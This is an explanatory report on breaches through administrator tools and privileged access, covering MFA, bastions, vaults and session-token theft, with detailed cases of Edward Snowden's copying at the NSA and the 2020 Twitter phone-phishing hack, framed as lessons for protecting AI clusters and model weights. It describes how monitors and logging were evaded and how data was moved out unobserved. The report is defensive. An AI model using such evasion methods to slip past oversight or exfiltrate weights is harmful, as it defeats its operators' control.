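# Breaches through administrator tools and privileged access systems: eight cases and their lessons for AI clusters

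## What administrator access is and how organisations guard it

Privileged access is the set of rights on a computer system that go beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading other people's files, changing their accounts or reconfiguring shared machines. Most people who hold it are system administrators, but the UK Department for Work and Pensions' security standard, *Privileged User Access* (2026), also counts IT helpdesk staff as privileged users and reports that attackers are increasingly keen to trick them. The standard also covers the right to modify an AI system's training data or its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it.

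No large system works without such rights. Someone has to add and remove employees' accounts, reset forgotten passwords, free up full disks and reverse bad updates. Google (2024), describing how it protects its production systems, aims to leave routine maintenance to automation but concedes that removing human access completely may not be viable, because the engineers responsible for a service need some way to repair it. Programs need privileged access too. A nightly backup job has to read every file it copies, and it does so through a service account, which is an account intended mainly or solely for software.

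The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber-intelligence agency, warns that an attacker who gains these rights can spread malware across many machines, create new accounts and open a database directly, bypassing the normal route where someone might notice. The attacker can then move the data out of the organisation (exfiltration). Attackers had obtained significant privileged access in most of the government network compromises that the agency has responded to.

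### Where the power sits

In a modern organisation, this power is concentrated in four places. The first is the administrator account for an operating system or cloud service. On a single machine, this account is called root or Administrator and can change everything. In a rented cloud, the equivalent account can create, copy or delete fleets of servers. The second is the identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID that logs users in to many other systems. Employees sign in once to reach their email, payroll and code repositories, so a person who controls the identity provider can in principle log in to those systems as anyone.

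The support console, which looks less powerful, is the internal page where support staff look up a user and fix the account, for instance by resetting a password or changing an email address. The last group of tools controls other people's devices. Device-management software installs programs and settings on thousands of laptops and phones, and can erase one that has gone missing. Remote-support software lets a technician see and control someone's screen from elsewhere.

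DWP sorts privileged functions into four tiers by the damage an attacker could do with them. Tier 0 is the root of trust, such as the cloud account that manages the privileges of all other accounts. Control of a critical database is in tier 1, and root access to a single front-end web server is in tier 2. A first-line support worker who resets passwords is in tier 3, where the department expects a compromise to be embarrassing but not catastrophic. But if the support worker could reset a tier 0 administrator's password, an attacker who compromised the support account could use it to take over the administrator's account. DWP therefore requires technical controls that stop lower-tier accounts from resetting the credentials of higher-tier ones.

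### One task, from login to log entry

Suppose an administrator at a company that follows the official advice has to change a setting on a payroll database. She first types her password into the identity provider's login page. A thief who learns the password can use her whole account unless the company requires a second check. An attacker gains more by taking control of her computer than by learning her password. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that he can then record keystrokes and extract the stored credentials of other privileged accounts, so it wants administrators to use a separate machine with no email or web browsing.

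The second check is multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs another proof besides the password, such as a phone prompt or a hardware key. Some kinds of MFA stop more attacks than others. If the phone only shows an "approve" button, an attacker who has the password can keep sending prompts until the user approves one. *Implementing Number Matching*, a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls this MFA fatigue or push bombing, and notes that people approve by accident or out of annoyance. Number matching makes the user enter a number from the login screen into the phone, so a user who can't see that screen can't approve the login. But a fake login page can still show the user the right number and relay their answers to the real site. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* therefore rates number matching and one-time codes as resistant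 to push bombing but vulnerable to phishing.

Phishing-resistant MFA closes that gap by using a cryptographic key bound to the genuine site, so a fake page receives nothing it can relay. CISA (2022) recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet make the change, and DWP already requires phishing-resistant methods for privileged functions. This step is critical because later systems cannot distinguish an attacker who gets past MFA from the real administrator.

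She still cannot connect to the database directly. She has to go through a bastion, a guarded server that all administrator connections must pass through (the Australian Signals Directorate calls it a jump box). Defenders can then monitor these connections in one place and treat any administrator connection from elsewhere as suspicious. An attacker who captures the bastion gains a network path to every server behind it, though in a well-built system he still lacks the credentials to log in to them. The Directorate cautions that even minor configuration mistakes can turn a jump box into a liability.

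Next she requests access through the privileged access management (PAM) system, software that stores administrators' credentials, grants permission to use them and records their use. She names the database and gives a reason, and the software checks her request against the company's policy. NIST's *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a 2018 draft guide from the US standards institute, gives a four-hour limit on privileged sessions as an example of such a policy. An attacker with her login can request whatever she could, while one with a PAM administrator's login can rewrite the policy.

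If the policy allows the request, the vault, which is the part of the PAM system that stores passwords, keys and other secrets, releases a credential. NIST describes two designs. In one, administrators share a set of powerful accounts, and the software fetches the database password for the session, can hide it from the user, and can change it as soon as she has finished. In the other, the PAM system raises the rights of her own account for the session and then lowers them again. The vault is the most valuable target on this route because a thief who captures it can open every system whose passwords it holds, while a single released password opens one system until the password is next changed.

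While she makes the change, an attacker who takes over her session has her rights on the database until it ends, and may be able to keep access afterwards. According to Google, someone with a command line on a production machine could alter a running program, steal more credentials or establish a lasting foothold. Many PAM systems record sessions for later replay. But in *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that log typed commands, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to audit. They prefer to replace the open command line with small tools that each perform one defined action, because auditors can understand the resulting log entries.

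Those entries go into the audit log, the record of who did what and when on a system. The database and the PAM system send their logs to a central store, where software searches for unusual activity and alerts an analyst. An attacker who can edit the log can remove his own traces, and even read-only access to the defenders' systems may show him how far the investigation has got. Organisations usually keep a central, backed-up copy of the log out of reach of the administrators whose actions it records. Even an intact log can reveal misuse only after it has happened, and somebody has to read it.

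Some accounts skip much of this route by design. A break-glass account is for emergencies in which the normal controls have failed or locked everyone out, so it has to work without them. Google keeps the keys for such lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Service accounts, which programs use, are a more common exception. A program can't approve a prompt on a phone, so many programs log in with a fixed secret, which a thief can also use after finding a copy in a script. DWP wants every privileged shared or service account to have an accountable owner and an expiry date, and prefers login methods that need no fixed secret.

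### Limiting what a login is worth

Standing privilege means administrative rights that an account holds even when no one is using them. An administrator with standing privilege over the payroll database could delete it on her day off, and so could anyone who stole her login.

Just-in-time access replaces those permanent rights with rights for one task, which the system withdraws after a set time. At Google, an engineer may be eligible for a powerful role without belonging to it. When she needs the role, she requests temporary membership and gives a business reason. A colleague approves the request, and the membership expires, typically in less than a day. Someone who steals her login while she isn't a member doesn't get the role's rights. The thief can still request them, so just-in-time access is much weaker where the system approves every request automatically.

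Least privilege is the rule that each account gets only the rights its work requires. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a careless company lets every customer-service representative open every customer's records, while a better one requires an open ticket for that customer and has software check that the ticket is real. The rule takes effort to maintain because somebody has to work out what each job needs, and staff lose time when that person gets it wrong.

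Two-person approval means that a sensitive action needs the consent of a second authorised person. For example, an administrator can't delete a backup until another agrees. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* recommends this to guard against insiders, and suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would endanger the public. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from her manager, or from someone standing over her desk. They think two-person approval has little value if nobody feels comfortable refusing.

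### Why a stolen session token defeats both password and MFA

After a user logs in, a website issues a random secret, the session token, which the browser usually keeps in a cookie and sends back with each request. The token proves that this browser has already logged in, so the site normally requires nothing else until the token expires. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the institute's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, explains that if users had to present their credentials continually, they would look for workarounds and security would suffer.

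An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. A thief can load it into his own browser, and the site will treat him as the administrator. He does not need a password or a second proof of identity, because the token was issued after the administrator had supplied both. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, adds that session cookies like this often stay valid for a long time even when nobody is using the application. Phishing-resistant MFA does not stop a thief from using a stolen token, because it protects the login and the theft happens afterwards.

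MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal Web Session Cookie* lists the disk, the browser's memory and network traffic as places where tokens can be found. A HAR file, a recording of a browser's web traffic that support staff use for troubleshooting, can also contain them, so a customer who sends such a file to a supplier may unknowingly send a working login.

Sites can limit the damage by ending sessions after a fixed time or a period of inactivity. Binding the token to a device protects more, because the browser must then prove cryptographically that it holds the secret, and a copied cookie is not enough. NIST still described this technology as emerging in 2025. An identity provider and each system behind it manage their sessions separately, so when an administrator logs out of the provider, a thief's session in her email may keep running.

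### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider has to take over an administrator's identity or find a flaw in the administrator's tools to gain the powers that an insider has already been given by the organisation. Passwords, phone prompts and hardware keys check that the person logging in is the account's rightful owner, so stronger login controls will not keep an insider out, though they may make it harder for him to deny later what he did.

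Barrett and colleagues apply this distinction to Google's own controls. For some risky operations, the company asks the user to confirm the request on a second, hardened device. This protects against an attacker who has taken over many of the company's workstations, but on its own it does not protect against an insider, who can simply confirm the request. Requiring approval from a different person protects against an insider acting alone.

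The line between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. NIST mentions disgruntled employees who misuse their colleagues' accounts, and MFA can stop them as it would an outsider. Least privilege, time limits, second approvals and log review restrain both insiders and outsiders who have got past the login, because the systems behind it treat them alike, but login controls don't stop insiders from misusing their own accounts.

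### How the eight cases were chosen

The cases run from 2012 to 2026. Insiders carried out two of them. Edward Snowden copied files at the US National Security Agency, and a cloud administrator stole data from the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti. Outsiders carried out the other six, which were the takeover of Twitter's account tools, two separate intrusions at Okta, and attacks on Uber, on the security supplier BeyondTrust and its customer the US Treasury, and on the medical-device maker Stryker. Cases were included only if administrative power was decisive in the attack and an official report, a court record or the victim's own account describes what happened.

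The eight cases are not a representative sample. They leave out breaches that victims kept quiet about and intrusions that a bastion or a cautious approver stopped early, since those seldom end in a court record. The cases can show how a particular control failed in a particular attack, or what it would have blocked, but not how often such controls fail. Six involved outsiders and two involved insiders, but this is not an estimate of the proportion elsewhere.

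## Edward Snowden at the NSA, 2012 to 2013: a system administrator copies classified files

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend American government networks. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had copied from the NSA's internal systems and passed to journalists. He did not have to break in because the NSA had given him a desk, an account and a system administrator's rights. The copying set off no traffic alert because it looked enough like his ordinary work.

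Most public knowledge of Snowden's methods comes from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*, released with heavy redactions in December 2016. The committee's staff worked on it for two years but did not interview Snowden, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution. They also did not interview his NSA colleagues and supervisors, and instead spoke to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with them. The account of the copying is better supported because it rests largely on an October 2014 paper in which the NSA reconstructed his methods from forensic evidence, although the agency was hardly neutral.

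### The post in Hawaii

Snowden had worked on NSA systems on and off since 2009 as a Dell employee. At the end of March 2012 he moved to Hawaii to become a general system administrator, still employed by Dell. He had standing administrative privileges, and part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers that ran Microsoft SharePoint, a program for storing and sharing documents.

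The NSA knew less about Snowden than the CIA did. He had worked at the CIA as a junior technician from 2006 to 2009. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in Scattered Castles, the database in which intelligence agencies look up each other's security clearances. The NSA had checked his record there in March 2009, before the entry appeared, and the database did not alert the agency when the entry was added. The contractor that reinvestigated Snowden for his clearance in 2011 did not speak to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated him differently had it known more.

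### Collecting the files

According to the committee, Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012. He used two tools, wget and DownThemAll, which automatically download files from a list of web addresses. Both were already on the classified networks for legitimate administrative work, because they work well over slow or unstable connections. Snowden supplied the lists and sometimes wrote short scripts to generate them. If an internal site numbered its pages 1, 2, 3, a script could collect them all in order. He gathered whatever the tools could reach on the NSA's internal network and on the classified pages of other intelligence agencies.

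The committee thought none of this required advanced computer skills. But James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, described Snowden to senators in 2014 as a highly skilled technician who knew how to avoid detection. Both descriptions may be fair, because downloading numbered pages is easy, but knowing which actions the NSA's logs would miss took some familiarity with the system.

Snowden next used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives, the folders on a shared server where each person keeps their own files. Administrators can open these folders because they maintain the server. The committee judged that the searches went beyond the access his job required. Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him for another NSA post, and he searched those for personnel files and papers about the decision. The committee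 cites the agency's deputy director as saying that Snowden also took an NSA employment test and its answers from the network. Snowden passed the test.

A least-privilege design would have let Snowden move files between servers but not read everyone's folders. A ticket rule like the one Barrett and colleagues describe for customer records would also have required him to have a reason on file for every drive he opened.

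The committee reports that Snowden asked several colleagues for their security credentials so that he could obtain information that they could open and he could not. MPR News' *NSA* describes a letter that the NSA sent to Congress in February 2014. According to the letter, a civilian employee told the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, a cryptographic key that identifies its owner to the network. The employee typed in the certificate's password, and Snowden captured it, gaining still wider access. The NSA accepted that the employee did not know what Snowden intended. It revoked the employee's security clearance, and he resigned in January 2014. A member of the military and a contractor also lost their access to NSA data, for reasons not given in the letter.

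Snowden denies this part of the story. "I never stole any passwords," he wrote in an online question-and-answer session in January 2014, and he also denied tricking "an army of co-workers." The NSA's version draws on an employee's admission, which carries some weight because it was against his own interest, but he also had reason to present himself as deceived. No trial has tested either account. If the NSA is right, its logs would have attributed some of Snowden's activity to a colleague, and an analyst reading them would have investigated that colleague first.

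### Getting the files off the network

Snowden first saved the files he had gathered to his own network drive. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that the drive was using far more space than most and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The declassified text mentions no other time when anyone questioned the copying.

The NSA also had automatic alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not trigger them. His job was to move files between SharePoint servers, so large transfers were normal for him. He was permitted to move that much data, and a monitor that measures volume cannot distinguish routine transfers from copying files to leak them. A tighter threshold would have produced false alarms about every administrator doing the same job. Anyone who limits outbound data to protect model weights faces the same problem.

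So far the files had only moved within the NSA. To remove them, Snowden needed a machine from which he could copy them unobserved. NSA Hawaii was then replacing ordinary desktop computers ("thick clients") with "thin clients", which consist of little more than a screen and a keyboard. A thin client displays a virtual desktop that runs on a distant server, where the files are also held. But the site had recently bought many ordinary desktops and did not want to waste them, so it compromised by using "thin-on-thick" workstations, full physical computers that did nothing except run virtual ones.

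Snowden asked for a thin-on-thick machine in late August 2012. These machines were common at the site, so he needed no special approval. The committee writes that the arrangement opened a loophole, and that he knew the NSA logged everything users did on thick clients while they were connected to the network. The government has redacted the sentences that explain how he avoided the logging. The remaining text suggests that the NSA's logging did not fully cover the physical computer, which ran the virtual one and still had its own drive and ports. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew of the weakness at the time.

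emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a hostile page-by-page commentary on the committee's report by a national-security blog, draws attention to two plainer gaps. Snowden's computer had a CD drive and a USB port, and he could copy data to removable media, such as discs and memory sticks, without a second person present. The Department of Defense Inspector General, whose auditors later examined the NSA's reforms, dates the removal of the documents from August 2012 to May 2013, which matches the date of the workstation request.

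In late March 2013 Snowden changed jobs and became an analyst for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA centre that defends military networks, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, so he went back after hours to his old desk, in an NSA building twenty minutes' drive away, and copied the documents there. His new job gave him no other reason to visit. Evidently the NSA had not removed his access to the old building and machine when he stopped needing them for work. It is also easier to define an alert for an analyst logging in at night from an administrator's workstation in another building than for a large transfer, because no normal duty involves such a login.

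On 15 May Snowden told his supervisor he needed two weeks' leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published the first story. According to the committee's dates, he had begun downloading files almost eleven months earlier.

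The committee names three relatively simple changes that would have greatly reduced the copying or prevented it. The NSA could have automatically detected malicious use of tools such as wget, physically disabled removable media on the workstations of staff who did not need them for work, and required two people for every transfer to removable media. The committee wrote with hindsight, and its proposals are not equally strong. Detection software would have had to distinguish Snowden's use of wget from that of administrators who needed it. An administrator could plausibly have claimed to need a working USB port for work. The two-person rule avoids both problems, but it works only if the second person checks what the first is copying.

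### What remains in dispute

Snowden called the committee's report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", The Intercept reported when the full text came out. Some of the criticism of the report concerns his biography. For example, the committee relied on an NSA security official for its account of his discharge from the army, but emptywheel points out that Snowden's official army record supports his version. Errors like this weaken the committee's portrait of him as a habitual liar, but they matter less to the technical account, which has other sources.

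The disagreement over the starting date is more relevant. The committee places the first mass downloads a few weeks after Snowden quarreled with NSA managers over a faulty software update, and eight months before the congressional testimony that he has called his breaking point. Snowden has said that the transfers of July 2012 were part of his job, which included moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. Theft would have produced much the same traffic as that work, which is why it triggered no alerts and why it is hard for an outsider to settle the date from what the government has released.

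Whether Snowden was a whistleblower is also disputed. The committee says he was not, because he disclosed secrets to the press and the committee found no evidence that he had first raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official. Snowden says he reported his concerns to more than ten officials and would return to the United States for a fair trial in which he could argue that the disclosures served the public interest.

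The intelligence agencies assessed that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, not counting another 374,000 that were blank. Because he downloaded in bulk, the total is better evidence of how much one administrator could reach than of what he was looking for. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the documents, or fewer than 1,500. Snowden insists that he has not shared the full collection with anyone, but the Defense Department reviewed every document because it could not be sure which had reached a foreign government. The committee doubts that even Snowden knows everything he took.

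### Forty initiatives

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme called Secure-the-Net to prevent a similar breach. It eventually had 40 initiatives in three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and closer oversight of staff. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

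Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to audit the NSA's post-Snowden reforms. Between January and July 2016, the auditors examined seven privileged-access initiatives that they considered higher-risk. They visited NSA headquarters near Washington, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. These sites were not a statistical sample and did not include Hawaii. The audit, DODIG-2016-129, became public in June 2017 after the *New York Times* sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*). The government removed most of the numbers before releasing it, so readers can see whether the totals rose or fell but not how large they were.

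| Initiative | Verdict | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | A written policy defines several levels of privileged access |
| Assess the number of system administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into three tiers and withdrew rights from some users |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
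| Two-stage authentication (MFA) for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk users could still log in without it |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover all privileged activity |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The NSA had no reliable starting figure, and later totals rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | The NSA had no reliable starting figure, and later totals rose |

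Government Executive (2017) reported that four of the seven steps had been implemented, though the auditors judged two of those four to be only partly in place.

After the leak, the NSA tried to reduce its number of privileged users, but it recorded the reform as finished without achieving its purpose. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many people had privileged access. It had tracked them in a manually updated spreadsheet, which officials no longer had when auditors asked for it. After the leak, the agency withdrew privileged access from a group of users who, according to its deputy chief information officer, were chosen arbitrarily. Between July and September 2013, these users had to apply by email, with a justification, to regain access. Other privileged users did not have to reapply. The NSA recorded the initiative as complete in July 2013, when the applications had only begun.

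The auditors could not confirm the reduction, because no document showed how many privileged users there had been before or after the purge. The emails they could obtain began in March 2014, and the number rose steadily from then on. The additional users may have needed their access, since the NSA might have cut too deeply at first or taken on new work. But the auditors objected that the agency had used its first reliable count as evidence of a reduction, when it should have used it as the baseline for one.

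The NSA had similar problems with data transfer agents, the staff it authorises to move data on and off its systems with removable media. Their number matters because each of them can legitimately carry files out of the network. The NSA also kept its list of these agents manually, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency took a stricter approach than it had with privileged users and required everyone who wanted the role to apply. By March it had received fewer requests than its old estimate of the number of agents, though officials admitted they could not substantiate that estimate. It counted the difference as a reduction and closed the initiative. Over the next twelve months the number of approved agents rose. Although the initiative's title described a reduction, the deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had been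 to overhaul the approval process and vet every agent, not to lower the total.

The NSA had introduced two-person access, which requires two authorised people to enter a server room together. But inside the rooms in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. People with a legitimate reason to be in the room could therefore reach machines unrelated to their task.

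The NSA had introduced two-stage authentication for only some of the administrators it rated as high-risk. Officials said they followed no formal process in deciding which members of one high-risk tier should receive it first. The House committee says the measure was still incomplete in July 2014, more than a year after the leak, and counts it among the simpler changes on the list.

Some of these measures have little bearing on what Snowden did. Two-person access to machine rooms would have done little to stop him because he worked at a desk, and a stronger login would not have kept him out of his own account. The initiatives that the auditors judged ineffective are more relevant to his method, because they concern who has administrative rights, what those people do with them, and who may copy data to removable media. The committee's preferred remedy, a second person for every transfer to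 removable media, was also part of Secure-the-Net but was not one of the seven initiatives in the audit. emptywheel noted in 2016 that the NSA by then required a second person for these transfers.

### The NSA's reply

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, agreed with all the auditors' recommendations but thought the report too harsh. He called the agency's progress "a good news story", given how suddenly the leak had come and how large and changeable the NSA's networks were. He argued that no single measure could remove the risk from insiders and that the agency relied on many layers of defence. He also said that finishing every initiative by June 2015 had not been feasible.

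Smithberger also objected to the auditors' sentence saying that the NSA was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. He asked them to describe the approach as tactical or reactive, because the agency had been under pressure to limit the danger quickly. The auditors accepted that description but kept the sentence. They thought the NSA should have had a strategy with a way to measure completion, even in an emergency. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, after it had carried out most of the initiatives.

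Both positions have some merit. Waiting for a full assessment in the summer of 2013 would have left the known gaps open for longer. But haste does not explain why the agency kept no record of how many users it had removed, or why the totals were still rising years later. The auditors were also dissatisfied with some of Smithberger's promises. His plan for two-stage authentication left out some system and network administrators, and he did not commit to automatic monitoring of everyone with privileged access.

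### Later audits

The Department of Defense Inspector General issued another report the following year, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), which covers both Secure-the-Net and its successor, Secure-the-Enterprise, which the NSA had launched in the summer of 2015. The findings are almost entirely blacked out, but the recommendations and the NSA's reply are partly legible. In the reply, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the agency's director, accepted that the NSA had lacked a comprehensive strategy with clear priorities, had failed to carry out its plans in full, had lacked sufficient internal controls, and had not set up adequate physical inspections.

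One recommendation was that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network and decide how to monitor those not yet covered. It came more than four years after Snowden had exploited a workstation that the NSA's logs did not cover. The agency replied that an automated tool had been identifying unmonitored machines and sending weekly notices about them since September 2017. It also said the whole programme aimed to prevent administrators from acting unobserved or hiding the traces afterwards, as Nickolas Sharp later tried to do at Ubiquiti.

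In its reply, the NSA also offers an explanation for the slow progress. Until August 2016, its chief information officer directly managed only the general office systems and the large mission systems. Other directorates ran their own networks, so a central order to tighten access did not lead to the same changes everywhere. A reorganisation that month put all the agency's networks under one directorate. The agency then compiled a single list of its enclaves, which are networks that sit behind their own boundary or stand alone, and was still discovering new ones in late 2017.

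The auditors and the NSA also disagreed about physical inspections. The auditors found that the NSA had carried out fewer random inspections at the entrances and exits of its buildings after Secure-the-Enterprise began. Exit inspections are the last chance to find a memory stick before someone carries it out. The agency answered that the auditors had left out separate exit checks by contractors, and that the total had risen once these were included. Rogers expected the remaining improvements to be ready by the third quarter of fiscal 2018 (April to June) and invited the auditors to come back afterwards. When the auditors published their report, they had closed none of their ten recommendations, and they considered that the NSA had not yet proposed adequate action on eight of them.

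Some of the old problems remained after the promised date. In a report covering October 2018 to March 2019, the NSA's inspector general, who is separate from the Defense Department's, found that data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person access and that staff were failing to scan removable media properly for viruses. ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019) and Defense One (2019) both describe these findings. The inspector general's report for April to September 2021 repeated them, according to Burgess's *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022). By then the NSA had also not acted on earlier recommendations about how it polices and manages removable media.

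The wording barely changes between 2019 and 2021, so the later report may repeat a standing list of problems rather than describe new inspections. Virus scanning also protects against malware brought in on a memory stick but does little to stop someone copying files onto one. Two-person access is the clearer case, because the NSA had the rule in 2013 and had partly applied it by 2016, yet its own inspectors were still reporting poor practice in 2021. Disagreement does not seem to have been the obstacle. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the same period of 2021 records 469 new recommendations on all subjects, and the agency's management agreed with every one.

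The most recent evidence covers the NSA's information security as a whole. An outside accounting firm tested it from October 2024 to the end of May 2025, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) summarises the result. The firm credited the agency with designing and introducing certain controls, but it made 13 findings and concluded that the overall programme did not meet the government's definition of effective, which requires a score of at least 4 out of 5. The public summary does not specify how many findings concern administrators or removable media, but it attributes the problems to managers not consistently implementing and enforcing existing security policies.

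## Twitter, July 2020: phone calls open the internal account tools

Unlike Snowden, who was given an administrator's account by the NSA, the hackers who broke into Twitter (now X) had to get their access from employees. They phoned Twitter's staff, pretended to be from the company's IT department and persuaded some of them to log in on a fake page. The hackers used those logins to reach the internal tools that support staff used to repair users' accounts. On the afternoon of 15 July 2020, they tweeted from the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Apple and others, promising to double any bitcoin that readers sent.

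The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and several cryptocurrency companies, investigated the attack on the state governor's orders and published its report in October 2020. DFS did not regulate Twitter, and it used the report to argue that Twitter needed a regulator. That aim may have influenced its description of the attack as simple. Its sequence of events is more reliable, because it matches Twitter's own shorter account, *An update on our security incident* (2020).

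### A call about the VPN

The calls began on the afternoon of 14 July, according to passages of the report in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. One or more hackers phoned several employees, claiming to be from the help desk and calling about a reported fault with the employee's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that lets someone at home use a company's internal systems. The story was easy to believe because Twitter's staff had worked remotely since March and often had trouble with the VPN. The hackers had researched employees' job titles and functions beforehand, as National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020) describes, and they used personal details about the people they called to seem genuine.

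The caller then directed the employee to a web page that looked identical to Twitter's VPN login page and had a similar address. While the employee typed a username and password into the fake page, the hackers typed the same details into the real one. The real page sent an MFA prompt to the employee's phone. Employees who thought they were logging in would expect this prompt, and some approved it, which let the hackers in.

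This relay differs from MFA fatigue, which an attacker later used against Uber, because the hackers did not have to wear anyone down with repeated prompts. Number matching would probably not have helped, since a caller can read the number out to the target. A hardware key would have stopped the relay because it is bound to the genuine site. DFS reached the same conclusion about physical security keys, according to BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation*, a later reconstruction that draws heavily on the DFS report.

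Some employees doubted the callers and reported them to Twitter's internal fraud-monitoring team, but TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* notes that DFS did not specify what the team did. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to Cooley (2020) in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*.

DFS found no evidence that any Twitter employee knowingly took part, though many people first suspected that someone inside the company had helped. Members of the online forums where these hackers gathered had boasted since at least 2017 of knowing "Twitter plugs", meaning cooperative employees.

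### The first account could not open the tools

The first employee whose login the hackers captured had no access to the account tools, so least privilege kept them from using that login to change any user's account. But the login did let them read Twitter's internal websites, including pages that explained how to reach other applications. Dark Reading's *Twitter Hack Analysis Drives Calls for Greater Security Regulation* (2020) recounts that the hackers learned from these pages whom to target next. They then successfully targeted employees who had access to the tools.

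Companies seldom treat their staff directories or help pages as secret, because new employees need them and hiding them from everyone without administrative rights would slow ordinary work. But a caller posing as a colleague can use them to choose targets and learn what to say. The restriction on the first account only meant that the hackers had to do some reading and deceive someone at least once more.

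Former employees told CNN that to reach the tools, staff also had to be on the company's network, either in the office or through the VPN, and then enter their corporate username and password. These two checks largely overlapped, because a successful relay call gave the hackers a VPN connection and, if the employee used one corporate password for both, the login for the tools as well.

### A second login system for every user

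Staff called the main tool "agent tools", according to CNN's *How the massive Twitter hack may have happened* (2020). It could show a user's phone number, location and the IP addresses they had logged in from. DFS found that authorised staff could also use Twitter's internal tools to change an account's email address, reset its password and turn its MFA on or off.

The former employees who spoke to CNN thought the hackers had probably used these functions to switch off MFA, if the owner used it, and replace the owner's email address with one of their own. When the hackers requested a password reset, Twitter would send the instructions to the new address, and they could choose a password and log in. The owner might not notice, because social media apps rarely log people out after a password change. Twitter has confirmed only the last steps, in which the attackers started password resets, logged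 in and tweeted.

Companies build such tools because people lose their phones and their email accounts. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told CNN that these powers are often used to help customers back into their accounts. But a tool that can replace an account's email address, password and MFA amounts to a second login system for every user. The owner can protect the ordinary login with a long password and a hardware key, but the security of the second depends on the employee's login.

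One former employee said Twitter's agent tools did not directly show users' private messages. The hackers could still read the messages by taking over an account and logging in as its owner.

The case also shows a limit of the tiers that the UK Department for Work and Pensions uses, which place first-line support workers who reset passwords at the lowest level. That ranking is reasonable when accounts matter mainly to their owners, but it fits Twitter less well, because support staff there could hand over a presidential candidate's account less than four months before an election.

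### How many people could use the tools

Two former Twitter employees told Reuters that, as of early 2020, more than a thousand employees and contractors could change account settings and hand control to others (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*). Some worked for outside firms such as Cognizant, an arrangement that also appears in the first Okta case. Twitter described access as "strictly limited" and granted only for valid business reasons, but declined to comment on the figure at the time.

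One of CNN's sources said hundreds of employees had access to agent tools. BTW Media attributes a figure of more than 1,000 employees to Twitter itself, covering tools for account maintenance, content review and related duties. The two figures may cover different tools, since Twitter had several and staff used them for moderating content as well as for support. Twitter's figure is the better-supported one for the tools as a whole, but those employees could not necessarily all take over any account. A former employee told CNN that an employee's role could limit which accounts they could open. DFS still judged the access too broad for the risk.

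Twitter had already restricted access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group after a rogue employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the hackers hijacked Joe Biden's account and not Trump's.

John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, proposed requiring two people to change key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers. The hackers would then have had to control two authorized employees' logins at once, or persuade a genuine second employee to approve the change. They deceived four people in about a day, so they might have managed to get two logins. But each takeover would have taken longer, and an honest approver could have asked why support was changing the email address on Biden's account.

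### The afternoon of 15 July

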